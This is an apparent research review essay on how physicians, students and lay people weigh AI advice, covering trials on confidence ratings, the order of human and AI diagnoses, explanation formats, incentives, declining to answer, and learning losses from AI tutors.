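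Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 85%. If the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 70% and 60%, the average is 75% and the light is red. If they rate it at 95%, 92% and 98%, the average is 95% and the light is orange, so physicians get a mild warning even about advice that all three models rate as almost certainly correct. The rating is not fully independent, because GPT-5.1 both gave the advice and helped rate it.

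Physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, but some benefit is likely.

This design is an alternative to structured reflection. A red light shows a physician which recommendation to doubt, but she does not have to wait, commit to an answer or list the evidence against it. On the cost-benefit account, people check advice when the chance of catching an error justifies the effort. Without the light, all six recommendations look equally doubtful. If the light were red for the three flawed ones and one sound one, a physician could check those four and skip the other two without missing an error.

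A physician could also use the light without thinking, by rejecting whatever is marked red. Her score would improve if the light was usually right, but she would be relying on three language models instead of one. The trial cannot show whether a better score came from this or from closer reading of the flagged cases. It also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both.

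The 7.6 points also average over right and wrong advice, so they could come from better judgement or from general suspicion. Both of these invented patterns would produce that average:

| | Change when advice is right | Change when advice is wrong | Average if half the advice is wrong | Average if a tenth is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians catch more errors | 0 | +15.2 points | +7.6 points | +1.5 points |
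| Physicians distrust all advice more | −5.0 points | +20.2 points | +7.6 points | −2.5 points |

If the AI were wrong a tenth of the time, the first pattern would still help a little, but the second would do harm. A secondary aim in the registration is to compare the effect across the three colours, which would help to tell these patterns apart.

The light may also be less reliable for errors that arise in ordinary use. The researchers planted the errors in this study, so a model that would have diagnosed the case correctly could easily disagree with the altered recommendation. When a model misjudges a case on its own, it may rate its wrong answer as highly as a correct one. The other two models may make the same mistake, particularly if the case is unusual. The light would then fail in the cases where physicians most needed it. Testing it on errors that ChatGPT made on its own would show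 how serious this problem is.

### Who should give the first opinion

The rating helps a physician who has already opened the AI's recommendation. Requiring her to diagnose the case before she sees it might also protect her judgement, as a similar requirement seems to have done in the meal experiment. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order with 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents.

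GPT-4 was instructed to work as a colleague. It analysed each case, then set its diagnoses beside the physician's in a table that showed where they agreed and disagreed, with a brief critique of each diagnosis. The physician could then question or argue with it. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians worked through the case alone, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then revised or kept their answers.

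| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians going first, before they saw the AI's analysis | 75% |
| The same physicians, afterwards | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The order made no detectable difference overall. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so they could have missed a smaller difference.

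Order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these parts (interval 1.1 to 16), the opposite of what one would expect if requiring physicians to answer first improved their decisions. The two groups scored almost equally on the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point difference covers only part of the score in a study that Everett and colleagues call exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

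One likely reason is that the AI scored higher than physicians did alone, and nobody had planted errors in its advice. Physicians could therefore improve by following it more, even if they couldn't tell when it was right. The same order might do harm with advice like that in the Pakistani trials.

Another reason is that the physicians' answers influenced the AI's. The AI was instructed to disregard their answers when making its own analysis, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A physician who went first may therefore have seen her own opinion repeated. If she had diagnosed a clot in the man with chest pain, she might have found a clot on the AI's list too and taken that as confirmation. The designers could probably prevent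 this by having the system finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

The groups differed in more than whether the physician or the AI went first. The physician-first group was meant to see the comparison table automatically, but the system failed to show it in 10% of those cases. The AI-first group could choose whether to see it. Six physicians in the physician-first group also departed from the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their answers. Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions of up to five people rather than individuals, which makes chance differences between the groups more likely.

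Seeing the AI's analysis second still seems to have helped. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. But this was the physicians' second look at the case, as in the 2010 availability experiment by Mamede and colleagues, and no group took a second look without the AI.

The comparison table's contribution is also unclear. An earlier trial with the same six cases, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 25 physicians ordinary ChatGPT and another 25 only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference well within chance, although the model alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for their better results. However, their physicians had to paste the full text of each case into the system, whereas those in the earlier trial chose what to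 ask. The later participants also had more experience with AI. To isolate the table's effect, researchers would have to give some physicians the same analysis without the table.

### Deference to good and bad advice

Evidence from dermatology gives more support to letting physicians make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from AI. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, describes what happened when a language model explained the AI's diagnosis.

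These explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Both changes were larger than for any other kind of explanation tested. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations would help lay people on average only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing reason for wrong advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

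However, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement deferred to it more, especially when it came with an explanation from a language model. Columbia DBMI concludes that physicians' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

This does not contradict the result from Everett and colleagues. Seeing the AI's advice first could make physicians defer to it more in both experiments and still improve scores in the one where the AI did better than physicians alone. Neither experiment shows that physicians examine the AI's reasons better when they form their own judgement first. As in the meal experiment, doing so may only preserve that judgement.

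An independent first diagnosis could also make good advice less useful. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if they arrived before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, advice that came after physicians had made their own diagnosis did change their answers, perhaps because they had to compare the two and decide whether to revise.

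### Reasons for one diagnosis, or a list of five

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the form of an AI's explanation affects how well physicians correct its mistakes. 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place, which makes this a more realistic test of how physicians handle AI errors than the trials that planted them.

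| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's first diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

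The ranges show how agreement varied depending on whether the AI's explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point improvement over working without AI was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also did significantly better than the version with little or no explanation (by 7.2 points) and the list (by 9.7 points).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the one with the barely explained diagnosis does not. Radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time with little or no explanation. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the barely explained diagnosis seems to have come from cases where the AI was right. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists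 agreed with its correct diagnoses slightly more often.

In a further analysis of only the cases where all three versions of the advice were right or all three were wrong, Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage for step-by-step reasoning. In another, which used all the cases and adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, it still did better. The first analysis leaves out the cases where the form of the answer changed GPT-4's accuracy, and the second relies on statistical adjustment to account for them. GPT-4 was wrong on five, seven and four of the 20 cases in the three versions, so the groups did not all see the same errors.

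Radiologists also showed little sign of checking the reasoning. If they had checked it, a faulty explanation should have made them more doubtful. But when GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists in the step-by-step group gave the same diagnosis 94% of the time if the explanation was wrong and 91% of the time if the explanation was right. Some of them may not have needed the explanation because they recognised the disease themselves. The experiment did not record their diagnoses before they saw GPT-4's, so its data cannot distinguish radiologists who followed GPT-4 from those who independently agreed with it.

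The list is the version most relevant to structured reflection because it resembles a finished reflection table. It contains alternative diagnoses generated by GPT-4, with reasons why each was more or less likely. Even with the alternatives laid out, when the top-ranked diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it at least 63% of the time, about twice as often as with the other versions.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages physicians from thinking of others. That can be only part of the explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second on the list. Radiologists may have trusted GPT-4's ranking and given little thought to the diagnoses below the first. Similarly, the Irish students who filled in reflection tables often wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose another.

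Physicians might do better if they filled in the table themselves instead of reading it, because they would have to go back to the case for each finding, but the experiment didn't test this. Its groups were also small, with 23 to 30 radiologists each, and 42 of the 156 people who agreed to take part did not finish.

### Deliberate reflection on an AI's suggestion

Searches of PubMed and the web found no trial in which physicians applied deliberate reflection to AI suggestions, taking the AI's diagnosis as well as their own through the steps that Kuhn and colleagues describe. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) proposes prompts to consider alternatives before accepting a suggestion, but only as a possible safeguard for future systems. The closest tests of forced thinking about clinical advice are the three interventions in psychiatry,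 which did not reduce the influence of a biased AI.

The answer forms that physicians filled in provide some indirect evidence. Goh and colleagues adapted their form from research on structured reflection. Participants named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings that supported and opposed each one, and then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The groups with and without ChatGPT both used this form, and Everett and colleagues reused it. The first trial in Pakistan also scored physicians on their supporting and opposing evidence.

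So the physicians in these trials were already doing much of what deliberate reflection requires. Those in the Pakistan trial still did far worse when the advice contained errors, which suggests that listing evidence on both sides is not enough by itself to expose a wrong recommendation.

The 2025 trial is not a fair test of deliberate reflection, though, because the procedure begins with the physician's own diagnosis and the trial did not require her to make one before opening ChatGPT. She could also take the evidence from the recommendation instead of looking for it in the case. For the man with chest pain, an AI that wrongly favoured a clot might list his long flight as evidence and omit his normal oxygen level. A physician who copied this into her form would complete the table without finding any new reason to doubt the clot.

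Every group in these trials completed the same form, which may also have hidden a benefit. If listing evidence helps physicians resist bad advice, it helped every group, and the drop in Pakistan might have been larger without it. No group gave only a final diagnosis. Researchers could add such a group to the Pakistani design and compare it with two others, one that completes the table after reading the advice and one that completes it beforehand and then adds the AI's diagnosis as another row.

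Such studies would also need to include physicians with different amounts of experience. In the 2012 analysis, which did not involve AI, deliberate reflection helped residents but not fourth-year students. In the dermatology study, experienced physicians were best at resisting wrong advice. Reflection may therefore work best for physicians who are already less likely to be misled, while students may not know which findings count against the AI's diagnosis.

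## Rewards and feedback for careful answers

The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in how to evaluate a language model's output, but they still did much worse when its advice contained errors. Perhaps they had too little reason to check each recommendation or lacked a good way to find the mistake. Structured reflection gives people a method for checking. If they mainly lack motivation, paying them for right answers might work just as well, without requiring them to fill in a table of findings. Two groups of researchers have tested this by rewarding accuracy and letting people think however they liked.

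### A tempting answer from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Isler and colleagues used the second version of this test. In the best-known problem from the original version, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball.

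Most people first think of 10 cents. The blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes an explanation by Kahneman and Frederick, who point out that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If x is the price of the ball in dollars, then

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. Finding this takes a little algebra or trial and error, but anyone can rule out 10 cents with one addition.

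In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o on each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. On a problem like the bat and ball, the wrong answer would be "10 cents", stated confidently.

People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those who could consult the chatbot got 71.0% right when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People ignored the chatbot on nearly half the problems, and these figures include those problems, so its effect when people consulted it was probably larger. When they consulted it, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

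The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not collect a first answer, so they could not tell who had changed their mind. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because it comes from a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

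### When giving in is sensible

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition or deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a specific task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator.

One objection is that people often should defer to a better source. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be optimal when the system is statistically superior. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it", because people then get more done in less time. He and Shaw worry more that, over time, people might lose skills or extend their trust to tasks the AI does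 badly.

Their own results support the objection more than one might expect. The chatbot was right about half the time, roughly as often as the participants. Averaged across right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot were about 51% accurate, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people treated the chatbot's advice the same way regardless of its overall accuracy, access to it would make them more accurate as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

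Participants could easily have done even better by checking the chatbot's answers. But the experiment measured what they answered, not how carefully they checked the advice. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot, received a wrong answer and gave that answer, even if the person had worked through the problem carefully and made the same mistake.

### Less time, or more to gain

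In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. On the one problem everyone did without the chatbot, 47% of people with unlimited time were right, compared with 33% of those under time pressure. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, time pressure reduced accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot's advice was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong.

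Shaw and Nave conclude that correct advice reduced the harm from time pressure. The results for people who used the chatbot regularly fit that conclusion, but those people had chosen to use it regularly. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and included everyone, time pressure lowered scores by 13.5 points both without the AI and with correct advice. Time pressure had no clear effect on how well people distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

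In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned after each problem whether they had been right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy with right advice | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 30.7% | 45.5% |
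| Right advice followed, when people asked for it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice followed, when people asked for it | 80.0% | 57.7% |

Discrimination rose from about 8 points to 35, and sensitivity, the signal detection measure, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. People followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become warier of the chatbot. Discrimination rose less with forcing in the meal experiment, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

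As in that experiment, the improvement may have come from people solving the problems better themselves rather than from reading the advice more closely. Payment and feedback raised their accuracy without the chatbot by 22 points.

With payment and feedback, people who got wrong advice were right 45.5% of the time, slightly more often than unpaid people working alone. By that standard, payment and feedback made up for all the harm from wrong advice. But people with the same payment and feedback were right 64.2% of the time without the chatbot. The gap between working alone and getting wrong advice was therefore 18.7 points, up from 11.7 without payment and feedback. The increase could be due to chance, because each person did only one problem without the chatbot, but there is no sign that the gap shrank.

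Shaw and Nave could not separate the effects of payment and feedback because everyone who received payment also received feedback. Feedback could improve people's later answers even if they did not care about the money. Someone who copies a wrong answer from the chatbot learns that it makes mistakes, and someone who gives the tempting answer herself learns that her first thoughts are unreliable on these problems.

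Outside an experiment, people often don't get feedback like this. A physician may not learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was right, and someone judging hotel reviews may never find out which were fake.

Even with payment and feedback, people working alone got about a third of the problems wrong. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) concluded from response times that unwillingness to spend time and effort plays only a limited role in why people fail the Cognitive Reflection Test. People who want the right answer can still fail to notice that 10 cents needs checking.

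In a planning experiment, a prize without feedback did not ensure that people checked AI advice carefully. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event. Participants could request ChatGPT's advice, from which the researchers had removed a key step. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but missed key information, despite a warning that AI systems can make mistakes.

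The prize may have been too small to matter. With 200 people competing, it was worth an average of 5 cents per plan, and there was no group without a prize for comparison. But offering money also doesn't show people what is missing from the advice. Like the plan for the council summary that left out follow-up actions, the advice contained nothing false for them to notice.

### Willingness to say "I don't know"

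Most experiments on AI advice require participants to give an answer, although people outside the laboratory can often say that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline by leaving the answer blank or writing that they did not know.

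Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions so that the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. In the first experiment, people could query it live. In the others, they saw one of three answers it had given earlier. For the turtle question, the three answers were grey, yellow with black patterns, and green.

Three of the experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The others had no money at stake.

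| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Stored answers on request | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| On request, with confidence ratings: no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with reminders of any stakes: no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
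| The same, with stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically, with reminders of any stakes: no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, with stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without the AI, people declined between 17% and 44% of the questions. With it, they rarely declined when money was at stake and hardly ever otherwise. This was true even when the advice appeared unrequested, as AI summaries do above search results.

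People got far fewer questions right with the advice, so some must have given up correct answers they knew or would have guessed. If the advice had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong guesses, they would have got as many right as before.

In the experiment that asked for confidence ratings, when nothing was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without the AI and 76 for people with it. If we read these ratings as percentages, people working alone were well calibrated, since they were right 28% of the time. With the AI, confidence exceeded accuracy by 66 points.

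Stakes restored only a little of the caution people lost when they used the AI. Where people saw reminders, the AI lowered the share of questions they declined by 30 points or more, and stakes raised it again by about 6 points. In the experiment without reminders, stakes had no detectable effect on declining. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would affect declining less when people had access to the AI, but the effects were similarly modest with and without it.

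Answering was usually a bad bet. A right answer won 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining did neither, so answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, people with the AI answered 16% of the questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, losing an average of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without the AI lost an average of about 3 cents.

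### What questions chosen to fool the AI can show

When advice is usually right, accepting it can be sensible, and people may say "I don't know" less often only because they now have a good source. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI got wrong, so they could show that people stop saying "I don't know" even when the advice makes them less accurate.

They go further and argue that the result cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions this way. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to models like these might reasonably expect a right answer about a film, even though that trust would be misplaced here.

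The experiments also cannot measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, because they saw almost no right advice. Participants who could choose whether to ask the AI asked it less often when stakes were present (in the experiment with reminders, 4.5 times compared with 5.3 without stakes). They may have become better at judging when to use it, or just more reluctant to use it.

The rates also don't measure how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use, where wrong answers are rarer and the questions differ. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the rate at which people decline to answer falls as much when the AI is usually right. If it does, the fall may matter much less, because the answers people give instead will mostly be correct.

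### The loss that incentives left

This table compares how much accuracy people lost when they had wrong AI advice instead of no AI. Each loss is the difference in accuracy between people with the same incentives, so trying harder in general does not count as resisting bad advice.

| Experiment | Loss without incentives | Loss with incentives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning problems, payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |
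| Film questions, confidence ratings (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 17.6 points | 16.1 points |
| Film questions, reminders of the stakes (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 17.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Film questions, advice shown automatically (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 19.9 points | 12.8 points |

Incentives closed a little over a third of the gap in the two film experiments with reminders, less than a tenth in the other film experiment, and none on the reasoning problems. A lack of motivation therefore seems to be part of the problem, but a loss of 11 to 19 points remained with these incentives. Larger incentives might have left a smaller loss, since on the cost-benefit account 10 or 20 cents may not have made checking worthwhile.

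The remaining loss shows how much a better method could improve results, but not that structured reflection would produce that improvement. Reflection is more likely to help with the reasoning problems. Someone who checked the chatbot's answer of 10 cents against the bat-and-ball problem would see that the total came to $1.20. But thinking harder won't tell her the colour of a turtle in a film she hasn't seen. For questions like that, it might help to ask her whether she knows the answer before showing her the AI's, so that she has already recorded "I don't know" when she reads a confident reply.

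Researchers could test motive and method together by repeating Shaw and Nave's experiment and adding the request for a justification that helped people in Isler and colleagues' experiment. One group would be paid, another would have to justify each answer, and both conditions would apply to a third group and neither to a fourth. All four would get the same mixture of right and wrong advice. If the group with both conditions did no better than the group that was only paid, people who are paid to be careful would already be doing whatever the request makes them do.

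## How people perform once the AI is taken away

Payment and feedback made people more accurate while they could still consult the chatbot, but they may later have to work without it. A prompt might improve their decisions now without helping them later, or it might slow their work now but build skill. When BIT took its chatbot away, neither the earlier advice nor the questions had a measurable effect, but that test came only minutes later.

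### Fewer right answers and more skipped problems

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants were given 15 fraction problems, ranging from simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to ones with three steps. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, and the other never had the AI. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Both groups could skip any problem and saw the correct solution whenever they got one wrong.

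The second experiment repeated this but added three easy problems before anyone could use the AI. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. Participants could use the AI on five questions and then did three without it.

| Unaided test | People analysed | Right, after using AI | Right, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
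| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based the exclusions on problems that people had done before the AI appeared, and lost about 12% of each group. The gap in accuracy was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first experiment.

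Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people were less willing to persist, because wrong answers carried no penalty. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel like more effort than before. But the pay was fixed, so right answers earned nothing either, and people had little reason to persist except their own interest or a wish to do the task well. The evidence is also less consistent on persistence than on accuracy, because the largest experiment found no clear difference in skipping.

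People who had used the AI seem to have done somewhat worse even on the problems they attempted, so skipping does not explain the whole loss of accuracy. Dividing right answers by problems attempted gives about 71% for people who had used the AI and 83% for those who had not in the first experiment, 79% and 83% in the second, and 83% and 90% in the third.

The people who had used AI had not necessarily lost any skill. The gap could also come from missed practice, because the group without AI had just worked through a series of similar problems and seen corrections to their mistakes, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. Everyone took the test immediately afterward, so the experiments cannot show whether the gap would last until the next day.

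### Who asks for answers, and who asks for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the 308 people in the AI group how they had used the AI. Most (61%) said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% said for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Those who asked for answers later got 65% of the test problems right and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints got 76% right and skipped 5%.

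The participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that hints protect people's skills. People who ask for hints may be more interested in the problems, and would then have done better on the test whatever the AI had told them. Liu and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are not necessarily causal. They found that the groups had similar scores before the AI was available, but those scores came from three easy problems, which are a poor measure of someone's patience with hard ones.

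The results of the people who ignored the AI show that such differences matter. They got 89% of the test problems right, compared with 77% in the group that never had access, although neither group had used the AI. The two groups had scored nearly the same before the main part of the experiment (about 78% and 76%, calculated from the reported changes). Most of the people who ignored the AI must have differed from the group without access in some way that the easy problems did not measure, and the same difference could also separate people who ask for hints from people who ask for answers.

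Random assignment should have put about the same mix of people in the group without AI. That group's average was 77%, which is compatible with very different effects of hints:

| How people with AI used it | Actual test score | Score without AI, if only answers do harm | Score without AI, if answers and hints do equal harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For answers | 65% | 75% | 72% |
| For hints | 76% | 76% | 83% |
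| Not at all | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Average | 71% | 77% | 77% |

The experiment cannot rule out either scenario. In the first, a designer could prevent the harm by making the AI give hints instead of answers. In the second, hints lower scores by 7 points, as answers do, and the people who ask for hints do better only because they were stronger to begin with.

### A tutor built to give hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes a field experiment in which the researchers decided which students got hints. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey. In the autumn of 2023, the students attended four 90-minute mathematics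 sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, which had instructions to act as a mathematics tutor. A second had a version that gave hints instead of answers and, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains, drew on input from teachers. The third used only textbooks and notes. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to this third group:

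| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | About the same score |

For every 20 practice problems students solved with a textbook, students with the ordinary chatbot solved about 30 and students with the tutor about 45. These gains did not show how well students would do without the chatbots. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", which left them worse off when they had to work alone.

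The safeguards largely prevented that harm, but they did not make the tutor better than a textbook. Students with the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems, which would normally lead to more learning, so the hints may often have supplied the step that students most needed to find for themselves. The trial also does not establish that withholding answers prevented the harm, because teachers helped with the tutor too, and their help may have improved its explanations.

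Offering hints also does little for students who don't ask for them. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes a two-year randomised trial by Oreopoulos and Low in 18 middle schools. The trial tested Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot from the education site Khan Academy. Students engaged with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what students gain from using Khan Academy without the chatbot. In a separate meta-analysis, human tutoring produced an average gain of 0.32 standard deviations.

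Asher and colleagues therefore built a tutor that steps in after every mistake. In their preregistered experiment, 400 adults practised turning word problems about fences into equations. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but someone who forgets the gate might write 2x + 2y = 500.

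One group then saw only the right equation, and a second also saw a standard explanation. A third group got the standard explanation and a few sentences from an AI about their particular mistake. In the fourth group, the AI withheld the answer and asked questions that led towards it. For example, it might ask the person who forgot the gate how much fencing that side needs.

People who answered the AI's questions did better on test questions like those they had practised. They scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who read explanations, whether standard ones or ones about their own mistakes. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the questioning group did better than about 59% of those who read explanations. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, so they were not looking for this result. Explanations of people's own mistakes worked no better than standard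 ones, and neither kind was reliably better than giving people just the answer.

The questions probably worked because people had to keep trying until they made progress. They corrected 64% of their errors in these conversations. But their sessions also took nearly twice as long, and no group spent that extra time on more fence problems, so the time itself may explain some of the benefit.

### Reflecting on a mistake or trying another problem

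In another experiment, *Benefit or Bottleneck?*, Asher and Carvalho compared reflection with more practice over the same amount of time. Carnegie Mellon University's *Reflection Prompts Can Slow Down Learning, CMU Study Shows* describes the set-up. Adults had eight minutes to learn some introductory Python, a programming language, from short exercises. After each exercise, an AI gave them feedback on their code. One group then went straight to the next exercise. The other saw the corrected code beside their attempt and had to explain in writing what had gone wrong and why.

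Both groups in *Benefit or Bottleneck?* received the same feedback, so the difference between them comes from the request to explain. That request doubled the time people spent on feedback and reduced the amount they practised by 40%. The people who kept practising did better at the end of the session. They also did slightly better on problems that required them to apply what they had learned in a new way, although this could be due to chance. Reflection did not improve any measure of performance, even for beginners, whom the researchers had expected to need it most.

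People who had to reflect did about six exercises for every ten done by the practice group. To learn as much overall, they would have had to learn two thirds more from each exercise. The researchers found that reflection did not make each exercise any more effective.

Self-explanation usually helps people learn, but the average benefit was smaller when the comparison group was given an explanation. Here the AI had already given everyone an explanation, so typing out the same point again may have added little. The fence questions were different because they replaced the explanation, and people had to find the correction themselves.

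Whether reflection is worth the time also depends on what else people could do with it. Someone learning Python can always do another exercise, which takes a minute or two at most, but a physician who skips a reflection table doesn't get another instructive patient. We therefore can't conclude much from an eight-minute lesson about people who see few cases and have time to think about each, and we can't tell from it whether explaining a mistake helps someone remember it a month later.

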